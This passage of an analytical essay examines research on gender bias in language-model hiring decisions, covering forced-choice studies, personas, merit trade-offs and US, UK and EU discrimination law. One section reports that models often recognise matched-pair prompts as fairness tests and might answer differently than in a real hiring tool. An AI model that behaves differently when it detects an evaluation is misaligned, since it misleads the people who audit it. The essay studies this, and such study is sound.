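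The agreement between a model's choices and employers' requests also depends on which candidate comes first. Ministral had the highest kappa when Mr. X came first. It usually chose the man in that order, so only adverts that asked for a woman required a different answer. When Ms. X came first, it chose the man so rarely that it cannot have followed more than about 15 per cent of the requests for men. Its kappa in that order would be at most about 0.16, even if it followed every request for a woman. A high kappa in one order is therefore weak evidence that a model reliably does what employers ask.

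Compliance with stated requests for a man or a woman can't explain most of the sorting by occupation, because so few adverts contain one. The sorting also remained when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi left those adverts out. It is harder to rule out a subtler kind of compliance, in which a model has learned which gender employers in each field usually want and guesses accordingly when the advert doesn't say. Across the broad occupational groups, Llama 3.1's callback rate for women had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of adverts asking for a woman. We would expect this correlation if the model held the stereotype itself, but also if it was predicting the preferences of employers who hold it.

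To separate the two, a researcher has to change the employer and keep the job the same. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) came close to this. The models tested screened real résumés one at a time, with prompts that always warned against bias. With little context, the gaps between groups were minimal. When the prompt added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. All the gender gaps that appeared favoured women.

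A model that only followed the prompt should have kept ignoring gender. A company's culture text might have signalled that the firm wanted more women, in which case favouring them would still be a kind of compliance. The instruction about the top 10 per cent contains no such signal, so its effect fits a general lean better. The instruction may have exposed an existing lean by placing more candidates near the cut-off, where a small bonus can change the decision.

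Models also differ widely in how far they comply with an employer. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) asked 18 models to select 25 interview questions from a list of 200, 50 of them unlawful under American employment law. When the models were given only details of the job, none chose more than 6.6 per cent unlawful questions on average. A memo stating that the company's insurer required candidates without existing health conditions raised the figure to 41.7 per cent for GPT-4o mini, well above the 25 per cent that random selection would give. With the same memo, the figure for the newer GPT-5.4 was 0.6 per cent.

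These choices were between questions rather than candidates, but they suggest that compliance could explain much of one model's behaviour and hardly any of another's. A forced-choice study could add a similar memo, in which the manager says who would fit the team best, and measure how much the answer changes.

### One model, eleven personalities

A line describing the recruiter's personality can change the result as much as a request in the advert. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi put ten such descriptions in front of the usual prompt for Llama 3.1, one for each end of five standard personality traits:

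| Personality in the prompt | Female callback rate | Index at parity | Kappa for stated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | 95.4% | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| High agreeableness | 78.6% | about 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Low extraversion | 61.5% | about 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Low conscientiousness | 47.8% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Low emotional stability | 44.6% | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| High extraversion | 43.8% | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| High emotional stability | 42.9% | about 0.25 | 0.56 |
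| None | 41.0% | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Low openness | 26.4% | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| High conscientiousness | 23.1% | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Low agreeableness | 11.0% | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The callback rate ranges from 11 to 95 per cent with the same adverts and the same two candidates. Refusals may explain much of the lowest figure, but not the rise to 95 per cent. Llama 3.1's slight lean towards men is therefore not a fixed feature of the model.

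Some of these changes look like predictions of what such a person would do. The description of high openness includes liberal views, and the description of low openness includes conservative ones. In a separate experiment, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to imagine that it was one of 99 historical figures. As Mary Wollstonecraft, an early advocate of women's rights, it chose the woman 99.1 per cent of the time.

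Role-play can't be the whole explanation, though, because all but four of the 99 figures raised the rate. Nearly everyone on a list of influential people from the past thousand years probably wouldn't be more inclined to interview women than the model is by default. The instruction to imagine being someone else may itself have shifted the answers too.

Sorting by occupation varied less across personalities than the overall callback rate did. The index at parity stayed between 0.25 and 0.35 for seven of the ten personalities, even though their callback rates ranged from 23 to 95 per cent. The three exceptions were the ones that often refused. The index measures only the amount of sorting, so the personalities could have assigned different jobs to women and still had similar values. Comparing the rates for each occupation would show whether they did.

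A preference that changes with the persona can still be real for each persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied which of two tasks Gemma 3 27B chose. They found a direction in the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) that predicted these choices. Strengthening the direction on one task and weakening it on the other moved the first task's chance of being chosen from about 1 to 99 per cent. The same direction partly predicted the choices of other personas, including an "evil" one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the default assistant's. The researchers found no clear sign of a further preference that the model kept whatever its persona.

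If this also holds for job candidates, the question "Does Llama 3.1 prefer men?" may have no answer until someone specifies the role the model is playing. The relevant result for an employer is the one from the prompt it actually uses.

### The agreeableness hypothesis

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest that the models' stereotypes come partly from an "agreeableness bias". In their account, training on human judgements rewards agreeable answers, so models learn to go along with what people ask for and expect. The experiments support the more cautious wording of the abstract, which calls the results consistent with such a bias, while the conclusion states the bias as a cause.

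Two findings support the hypothesis. The models mostly followed employers' stated requests, and the low-agreeableness persona reduced Llama 3.1's index at parity from 0.25 to 0.14. The historical figures add a little support, since the index was about 0.02 higher for each additional point of agreeableness, as rated by the model on a seven-point scale.

Other results are harder to explain by agreeableness. If agreeableness made the model follow requests, the agreeable persona should have followed many more than the disagreeable one. But their kappas were similar, at 0.26 and 0.23, and both were far below the 0.77 without a persona. The agreeable persona also sorted jobs no more strongly than the default. The default may already be as agreeable as the prompt can make it, but that would not explain why the agreeable persona followed fewer requests than the default.

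The comparison of kappas also has a weakness, because a persona that names the woman nearly every time can't follow many requests for men, whatever its attitude to employers. The agreeable persona named the woman 79 per cent of the time, and the disagreeable persona had the opposite problem.

Low conscientiousness and low emotional stability reduced sorting even more than low agreeableness did. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest that those two personas may choose more arbitrarily, and the same could be partly true of the disagreeable one. Its description also includes immorality, selfishness and arrogance, which go well beyond being hard to please.

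Using a persona is an indirect way to study the effects of training. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on human judgements, using the same adverts and presenting the candidates in both orders. If the hypothesis is right, the model should follow more requests and sort jobs by gender more strongly after this training.

### What a stable preference would require

In ordinary use, a preference survives small changes in how someone asks the question. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies this standard to choices between short-term and long-term options. If reordering or relabelling the options flips a model's choice, the model "is not expressing a preference, it is responding to surface form". Across 30 models, changing the scenario around the choice shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage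 points and others' hardly at all.

That standard is too strict for a single pair of candidates, because a model can slightly prefer one gender and still be strongly influenced by the order in which the candidates appear. It works better for averages. A stable preference for women would mean that the woman's average chance of being chosen stays above one half when the researcher rewords the question, reverses the order, changes the job or gives the model another role. Allowing the model to declare a tie may make it express the preference less often, but should not reverse it.

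No study tests all of these changes on the same models. Rozado found a lean towards women across several prompt wordings and in nearly every profession, but only when the two orders were averaged. Judging by the pooled figures, the 22 models chose the woman about 70 per cent of the time when she was listed first and only about 43 per cent when she was listed second. Rozado also didn't assign the models different roles or let them declare a tie. In the callback study, Gemma, Llama 3 and Granite favoured women in both orders, but the study used one basic wording and no personas. Llama 3.1's lean also holds in both orders, unlike Ministral's, but a change of persona can reverse it.

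The evidence for stereotyped sorting is stronger than the evidence for a stable lean towards either gender. The sorting appears in real adverts, in adverts that researchers wrote and in stories where no one had to choose, and it often remains when the overall rate changes greatly. The evidence can't yet show whether a model makes these associations its own standard or attributes them to the employer. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) changes one factor at a time, such as the gender of the names or the role of the decision-maker, and keeps the rest of the scenario fixed. The same design would help in a hiring test, where the same advert could come from an employer known to prefer men, one known to prefer women and one with no known preference.

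Most of the detailed results here come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and more capable models may be more consistent. Mahajan and colleagues found that the values a model expressed when it could stay neutral predicted its forced decisions better in more capable models, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between capability and consistency across 16 models. When they instructed models to follow the models' own stated ranking of values, many models' decisions moved further from that ranking.

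## From a forced choice to a claim of hiring bias

Press reports usually present forced-choice results as findings about hiring. eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025), which covers Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's study, is typical. Its first sentence describes the models as tools "used in hiring decisions" that favour men, most of all for well-paid jobs. To get from the experiment to that sentence, a reader has to accept five premises, which the article leaves unstated:

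1. The candidates' gender caused the model's choices.
2. The model leans the same way when the order and wording of the question change.
3. The lean persists when one candidate is better qualified.
4. Hiring systems put this kind of question to models, and people act on the answers.
5. Preferring one gender when the candidates are equal is wrong or unlawful.

The same five premises lead from Rozado's results to the opposite claim, that models discriminate against men.

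### Whether gender caused the choice

The evidence for this premise is strong when researchers swap the gender labels, as Rozado did. Men and women then have the same documents overall, so only the labels can explain why the models choose women 56.9 per cent of the time.

The percentage also gives a minimum for how many pairs gender affected. If a model ignores gender and prefers one of the two résumés, the woman and the man win once each. For women to reach 56.9 per cent overall, the share of pairs in which the woman won both times must have exceeded the share in which the man did by 13.8 percentage points. Gender therefore changed the result for at least about one pair in seven.

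The forced choice resembles a test that American courts use. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that an employer discriminates because of sex if changing the employee's sex would have changed the decision. Researchers can apply this test to a model by repeating a decision with only the applicant's sex changed, which is rarely possible with human decisions.

The premise is weaker when the candidates appear in only one order. eWeek reports that Ministral recommended women 1.4 per cent of the time, but does not mention that the prompts listed the man first, which explains most of this figure. This objection does not apply to the other five models, which favoured the same gender in both orders.

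### Whether the lean survives a new prompt

The lean towards women that Rozado found persisted through several changes of wording, while a change of persona could reverse Llama 3.1's lean towards men. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested wording differently. They gave 120 real résumés, under different names or pronouns, to seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. In separate conversations, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the person and what to pay.

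The models were 14.46 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Gerszberg and colleagues then asked the models to give reasons, or reminded them of the company's commitment to diversity and fairness. Neither change reliably reduced the differences between genders. With one of the prompts meant to reduce bias, a Llama 2 model was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man.

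Asking for reasons made the models much stricter, reducing the share of candidates hired by up to 40 per cent. A preference can therefore persist under a new wording even when that wording greatly changes how many candidates are hired. But the models judged each candidate separately, and a forced choice may give different results.

### When one candidate is better

A model that favours women when two candidates are equally qualified may still choose the better candidate when they are not. Most forced-choice studies cannot test this, because their candidates are equally qualified by design.

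Castleman and colleagues did test unequal pairs. One résumé in each pair had every relevant qualification in the other, plus one to three more. The models could abstain, but that was always wrong for these pairs. In the first two columns of figures, the lower value is for résumés that Claude wrote and the higher value is for those that Gemini wrote. The last column is what remains for software engineers after subtracting the correct choices and abstentions, so rounding can shift it by a point.

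| Model | Better candidate chosen, one qualification apart | Better candidate chosen, three apart | Weaker software engineer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 14% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 0% |
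| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 0% |

When the candidates differed by one qualification, the models chose the better one in 44 to 93 per cent of cases. Nearly all the errors were abstentions, and only Llama 3.1 8B often chose the weaker candidate. Some of the abstentions are easy to defend. In one pair, the better candidate's only advantage was a sentence in the summary about "technical curiosity" and a passion for new internet technologies. Six of the nine models declared a tie, as many recruiters probably would.

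In another set of unequal pairs, the names suggested different races or genders. Castleman and colleagues counted an error whenever a model chose the weaker candidate or abstained:

| Group of the weaker candidate | Error rate |
|---|---|
| White men | 39% |
| White women | 42% |
| Black men | 44% |
| Black women | 46% |

The simple average is 41.5 per cent for men and 44 per cent for women. The 2.5-point difference is consistent with a lean towards women, but it is small enough to be chance if the models tend to fail on the same pairs. It also doesn't show how often the models chose a weaker woman over a better man, since the errors include abstentions and some of the pairs differed in race rather than gender.

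These error rates are surprisingly high, given that the models failed on about 27 per cent of even the hardest pairs when both candidates had the same race and gender. Visible differences in race or gender may have led the models to abstain more often, or the two calculations may count errors differently.

Castleman and colleagues suggest that training to reduce bias may have gone too far, so that demographic signals override relevant qualifications. Their data do not establish this, because the clear preference for women and Black candidates appeared between equally qualified candidates, where there was no difference in qualifications to override.

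The best evidence that a gender preference persists when candidates differ comes from JobFair, an earlier test with real résumés. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the gender bias in that test stayed largely the same when researchers changed the résumés' content. But even a constant bonus for one gender changes fewer choices as the difference in merit between candidates grows.

### How much merit a gender cue outweighs

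A forced choice between equally qualified candidates doesn't measure how many extra qualifications or years of experience a man would need for the model to choose him as often as the woman.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, came closest to measuring hiring bias. They work at Malt, a company in Paris, and studied a large European marketplace for freelancers. They created 10,800 software developer profiles that combined every level of experience, skill, price, reputation, education and other features with first names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the marketplace uses, rated on a ten-point scale how likely each freelancer was to be hired for each of 16 projects.

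Because every combination appears equally often, the effect of each feature can be separated from the others:

| Change to a strong profile | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience when the project requires five | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the marketplace | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Closely related technical skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
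| European woman's name instead of a European man's | +0.002, not significant |

Spreading the penalty for inexperience evenly over the four missing years makes each year worth about 0.56 points, so the woman's name is worth little more than a day of experience. The calculation is crude, but comparing these effects is reasonable because adding up such effects explains 90 per cent of the variation in the scores.

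An average close to zero can hide differences in how the model treats women and men. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model penalised women slightly more than men for charging too little and slightly less for lacking experience. A more serious limitation is that the result covers only one model rating one candidate at a time. When they had the model rank profiles side by side, demographic characteristics had a larger effect.

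To measure this in a forced choice, researchers need pairs in which the man is sometimes better, the woman is sometimes better and sometimes neither is. Another term in the log-odds model describes the result:

log-odds of choosing the woman = *g* + *m* × *d* ± *b*

Here *d* is how many more relevant qualifications the woman has than the man, *m* is the effect of each one, and *g* and *b* are the gender and order effects as before. The man needs *g*/*m* extra qualifications to offset the gender effect.

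Suppose two models each choose the woman 57 per cent of the time when the candidates are equally qualified. When both candidates are the same gender, model A chooses the candidate with one extra qualification 95 per cent of the time, and model B 60 per cent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Woman chosen when candidates are equal | 57% | 57% |
| Woman chosen when the man has one more qualification | 7% | 47% |
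| The same, without a gender preference | 5% | 40% |
| Extra qualifications the man needs to draw level | 0.10 | 0.70 |

A study of equally qualified candidates would report the same gender preference for both models. But model B is much worse for a well-qualified man, because it barely responds to qualifications, so its preference for women has a larger share in the decision.

A good experiment could use Castleman and colleagues' method to write pairs of candidates who differ by zero to three qualifications. The model would see each pair in both orders and with the names swapped, and pairs of two men or two women would show how it responds to merit alone. The researcher could first allow the model to answer that the candidates are tied, then force a choice on the same pairs. Detecting model A's difference of 7 against 5 per cent would take a little under 4,000 answers for each percentage,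 which would cost little to collect from a language model.

Showing people the same pairs would help, since a model that gives women a bonus worth a tenth of a qualification might still be fairer than the recruiter it replaces. The experiment in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) could serve as a template. In it, 1,725 people with hiring experience in Britain and the United States saw two fictitious CVs side by side and chose one candidate to invite for an interview. To make such answers more honest, Hoffmann and colleagues propose telling recruiters that their choices will influence which real freelancers are later recommended to them.

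### What hiring software asks a model

No study shows that an employer asks a model to choose between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". Chaturvedi told the technology site The Register that "we don't conclusively know which companies might be using these models", a remark eWeek quotes near the end of its article. Companies usually don't disclose which models they use.

Estimates of how many employers use AI vary widely. Castleman and colleagues repeat a claim that roughly 90 per cent of employers use automated tools to filter and rank applicants, but say reliable statistics are hard to find. Gerszberg and colleagues cite a professional association's survey in which about one organisation in four used automation or AI in hiring. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither is specific to language models.

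A hiring tool may have a model score each application separately and then sort the scores, which is close to what Hoffmann and colleagues tested. It may also have the model rank a batch of applications. With either method, a small bonus for one gender can make a candidate of the other gender miss an interview, but only if that candidate is near the cut-off.

A forced choice has one direct application. Castleman and colleagues point out that software can build a complete ranking by comparing candidates two at a time. Most of those comparisons would be between people who differ in merit, but the researchers suspect that in competitive hiring many applicants differ only slightly, which would make near-ties common where they matter most.

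*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. To test how much protection this review offers, the researchers had 528 people in the United States choose three of five candidates for an interview. Four were equally qualified men, two White and two from one other racial group, and the fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes and, in most rounds, saw recommendations from a simulated AI system.

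For well-paid jobs, the participants chose more White than non-White candidates this often:

| Recommendations | Chance of a White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately in favour of non-White candidates | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched the system's rates almost exactly. Even people who later described the recommendations as poor often followed them, and hiring experience made no detectable difference.

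Wilson and colleagues tested race rather than gender because earlier work had found larger racial than gender gaps in this kind of software. Their candidates were equally good, so participants could follow a recommendation without choosing a weaker candidate. Professional recruiters who know the job might resist a recommendation to interview someone weaker. But the experiment is a fairly good guide to what happens after a forced choice between equals, because a reviewer who sees no difference between two applicants has little reason to overrule the software.

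### Comparisons that models recognise as tests

A model may behave differently in an experiment than in a hiring tool if it recognises the experiment. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each of five recent models a request it had already answered and asked, in a new conversation and without a list of options, what the request was for. When one application had appeared under four names that suggested different races, 89 per cent of the answers described the request as a test of fairness or bias.

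| Request | Described as a fairness or bias test |
|---|---|
| Identical applications, names suggesting different races | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 89% |
| Applications of different quality, names suggesting different races | 2% |
| One application | 0% |

The second row suggests that the models were reacting to identical applications, not to race. When Vohra and Ravikiran instead offered a list of possible purposes, the models classified 74 per cent of comparisons with no racial contrast as fairness tests, evidently because the list included that option.

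A model can probably easily recognise a prompt as a test if it describes a man and a woman with "same skills and background" and mentions nothing else about them. A model that has learned to avoid appearing sexist might then favour the woman or refuse to choose. The result would describe how the model behaves in tests, but a real hiring tool using the same model could get different answers when it receives two ordinary applications.

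There are two reasons not to dismiss forced-choice results on this ground. First, the models identified the purpose when asked afterwards, which doesn't prove they had noticed it while answering. Second, disguising the comparison did not uncover a hidden preference in this study, since no gender difference remained statistically significant after correction. A researcher could settle the matter for forced choices by hiding the matched pair in a longer list of ordinary applicants and comparing the results.

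### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to refuse to hire someone because of sex, and it protects men as well as women. The law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice, such as a strength test, that excludes one group much more often and is not necessary for the job.

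The four-fifths rule helps to detect disparate impact. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In Rozado's résumé test, models chose 43.1 per cent of the men and 56.9 per cent of the women, so the ratio is

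43.1 / 56.9 = 0.76.

This ratio is below 0.8, which appears to show adverse impact against men. But a forced choice pushes the two selection rates apart, because every woman chosen means a man rejected. Any share above 55.6 per cent for one gender puts the ratio below 0.8.

Suppose 1,000 vacancies each attract one man and one woman, and an employer may invite both or neither. The employer invites both for 300 vacancies, neither for 600 and only one person for the remaining 100, with the same preference for women as in Rozado's test:

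| | Women invited | Men invited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer must invite exactly one | 569 | 431 | 0.76 |
| Employer may invite both or neither | 357 | 343 | 0.96 |

The preference among the contested vacancies is the same in both rows, but only the forced choice fails the rule. Gerszberg and colleagues' real data on separate hiring decisions also show a preference that passes the rule. If women are 14.46 per cent more likely to be hired, the ratio of men's hiring rate to women's is 1/1.1446, or 0.87, which passes.

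An employer who rejects a man because he is a man has treated him unlawfully, even if the overall ratio is above 0.8. The four-fifths rule was designed for an employer's actual applicants, who differ in merit, and is of little use for judging a set of artificial ties. Evidence that swapping the gender label changes the decision bears more directly on disparate treatment, although it is less clear how courts would apply the intent requirement to an employer that did not know of the model's preference.

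The guidelines may be rescinded. The Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that their approach to disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, and the federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its rules, effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent a plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but National Law Review noted that none had yet appeared.

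Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, stresses that the agenda states what the EEOC intends and does not change existing law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rescinding the guidelines would not remove it. DLA Piper's *US federal* updates advise employers to keep monitoring for adverse impact, although the Justice Department now considers the guidelines on disparate-impact liability unconstitutional.

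### New York's bias audits

New York City uses a similar ratio in Local Law 144 of 2021, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law lets employers use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires these ratios for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but sets no minimum ratio.

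The median rule can exaggerate a small difference, as a forced choice does. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, if a tool gave every woman 8.6 out of 10 and every man 8.5, all the women and none of the men would be above the median, so the men's ratio would be zero.

A forced-choice experiment cannot normally replace such an audit, because the city's rules require data from the tool's actual use and allow test data only when too little usage data exists. However, men and women who apply for the same job may differ in qualifications, so a low ratio in an audit of real applicants could come from the applicants and not from the tool. The experiment avoids this problem by comparing equally qualified men and women.

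### When the law allows a preference in a tie

European law has dealt with ties between equally qualified men and women since the 1990s. In *Kalanke* (1995), two candidates competed for a section manager post in the parks department of Bremen, Germany. A state law automatically gave priority to an equally qualified woman wherever women held fewer than half the posts. The European Court of Justice ruled that such absolute and unconditional priority was unlawful because it went beyond promoting equal opportunities.

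Two years later, in *Marschall* (1997), the court accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia, where a male teacher had lost a promotion to an equally qualified woman. Unlike the earlier rule, this one let an employer choose the man if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference for the woman. The court required an objective assessment of each candidate's individual circumstances. It also reasoned that men and women with equal qualifications do not necessarily have equal chances, because employers may assume that a woman will interrupt her career for her family.

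In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the court rejected a Swedish rule that allowed a sufficiently qualified woman to be appointed ahead of a better-qualified man. How large a difference in merit a preference outweighs is therefore a legal question as well as a statistical one.

Section 159 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 permits an employer to choose a candidate because of a characteristic such as sex, but only if all of these conditions hold:

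- The employer reasonably thinks that people with that characteristic are at a disadvantage or are under-represented.
- The candidate is as qualified as the one rejected.
- The employer has no policy of favouring people with that characteristic.
- The choice is a proportionate way to address the disadvantage or under-representation.

An employer can't satisfy the second condition by declaring candidates equal. Cheshire Police treated 127 applicants who had passed an interview as equally good, then gave preference to some of them. In 2019, an employment tribunal found that the applicants were not equal and that the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man.

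American law has a comparable exception, though a contested one. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the promotion of Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 in an interview to Joyce's 73. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman, and it had a voluntary plan to correct the imbalance. In mid-2026 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on such plans, but J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the withdrawal does not reverse the court's decision.

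A language model's automatic lean towards women would be hard to defend under any of these rules. The lean does not rest on any finding that women are under-represented in the employer's workforce, and a preference that applies to every vacancy looks much like the policy that section 159 forbids. The lean Rozado found also tended to be stronger in professions where women already make up more of the workforce, whereas the legal exceptions are meant for jobs where women are scarce. These exceptions give even less support to a lean towards men in male-dominated work.

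Callback parity may also cause a legal problem. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by sex on employment tests. An employer that moves a decision threshold until women get half the recommendations could violate that ban if a court regarded the model's judgement as a test.

### Which lean does more harm

Rozado considers the lean towards women unequal treatment. He distinguishes individual fairness, which requires treating similar people alike regardless of group, from group fairness, which may allow treating people differently to make outcomes more equal. Under individual fairness, a man who loses a tie because he is a man has been wronged, and the history of discrimination against women doesn't change that. All 22 models in the résumé test showed the lean towards women.

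People who worry more about the lean towards men point to the jobs and pay at stake. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted the models to recommend equal numbers of men and women, five of the six still matched women with lower-paid jobs. In the Bocconi experiment, women were less likely than men to pass a first screening in the most male-dominated occupations. On this view, a few extra interviews for women in fields where they do well can't make up for steering them away from well-paid work, especially when they already earn less than men.

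Gerszberg and colleagues found that language models hired women more often, but most of the models offered women less money for the same résumé. GPT-4 and Gemini were exceptions to this pattern. The largest gap was in consulting, where a model from Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. The average gap across all industries was under three cents. If the hiring and pay averages could be combined, a woman's expected pay would still be higher, since a 14 per cent better chance of a job outweighs 3 per cent less pay. But later salaries are often based on earlier ones, so a lower first offer can cost more over a career than in the first year.

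Part of this disagreement is factual. The evidence that models lean towards men for well-paid jobs comes largely from small models and depends on how the researcher sets the threshold. The evidence for a lean towards women includes larger and more recent models. Data on the models that employers use could change either assessment.

The remaining disagreement is about what fairness requires, and it affects the choice of remedy. Rozado recommends removing names and other signs of gender from applications, averaging a model's decisions over random orderings of the candidates, and monitoring the results for each group. Hiding gender directly addresses unequal treatment of identical applications. It does less to address concerns about women's access to well-paid jobs, because a model can still respond to hobbies, career breaks and writing styles that differ between men and women.
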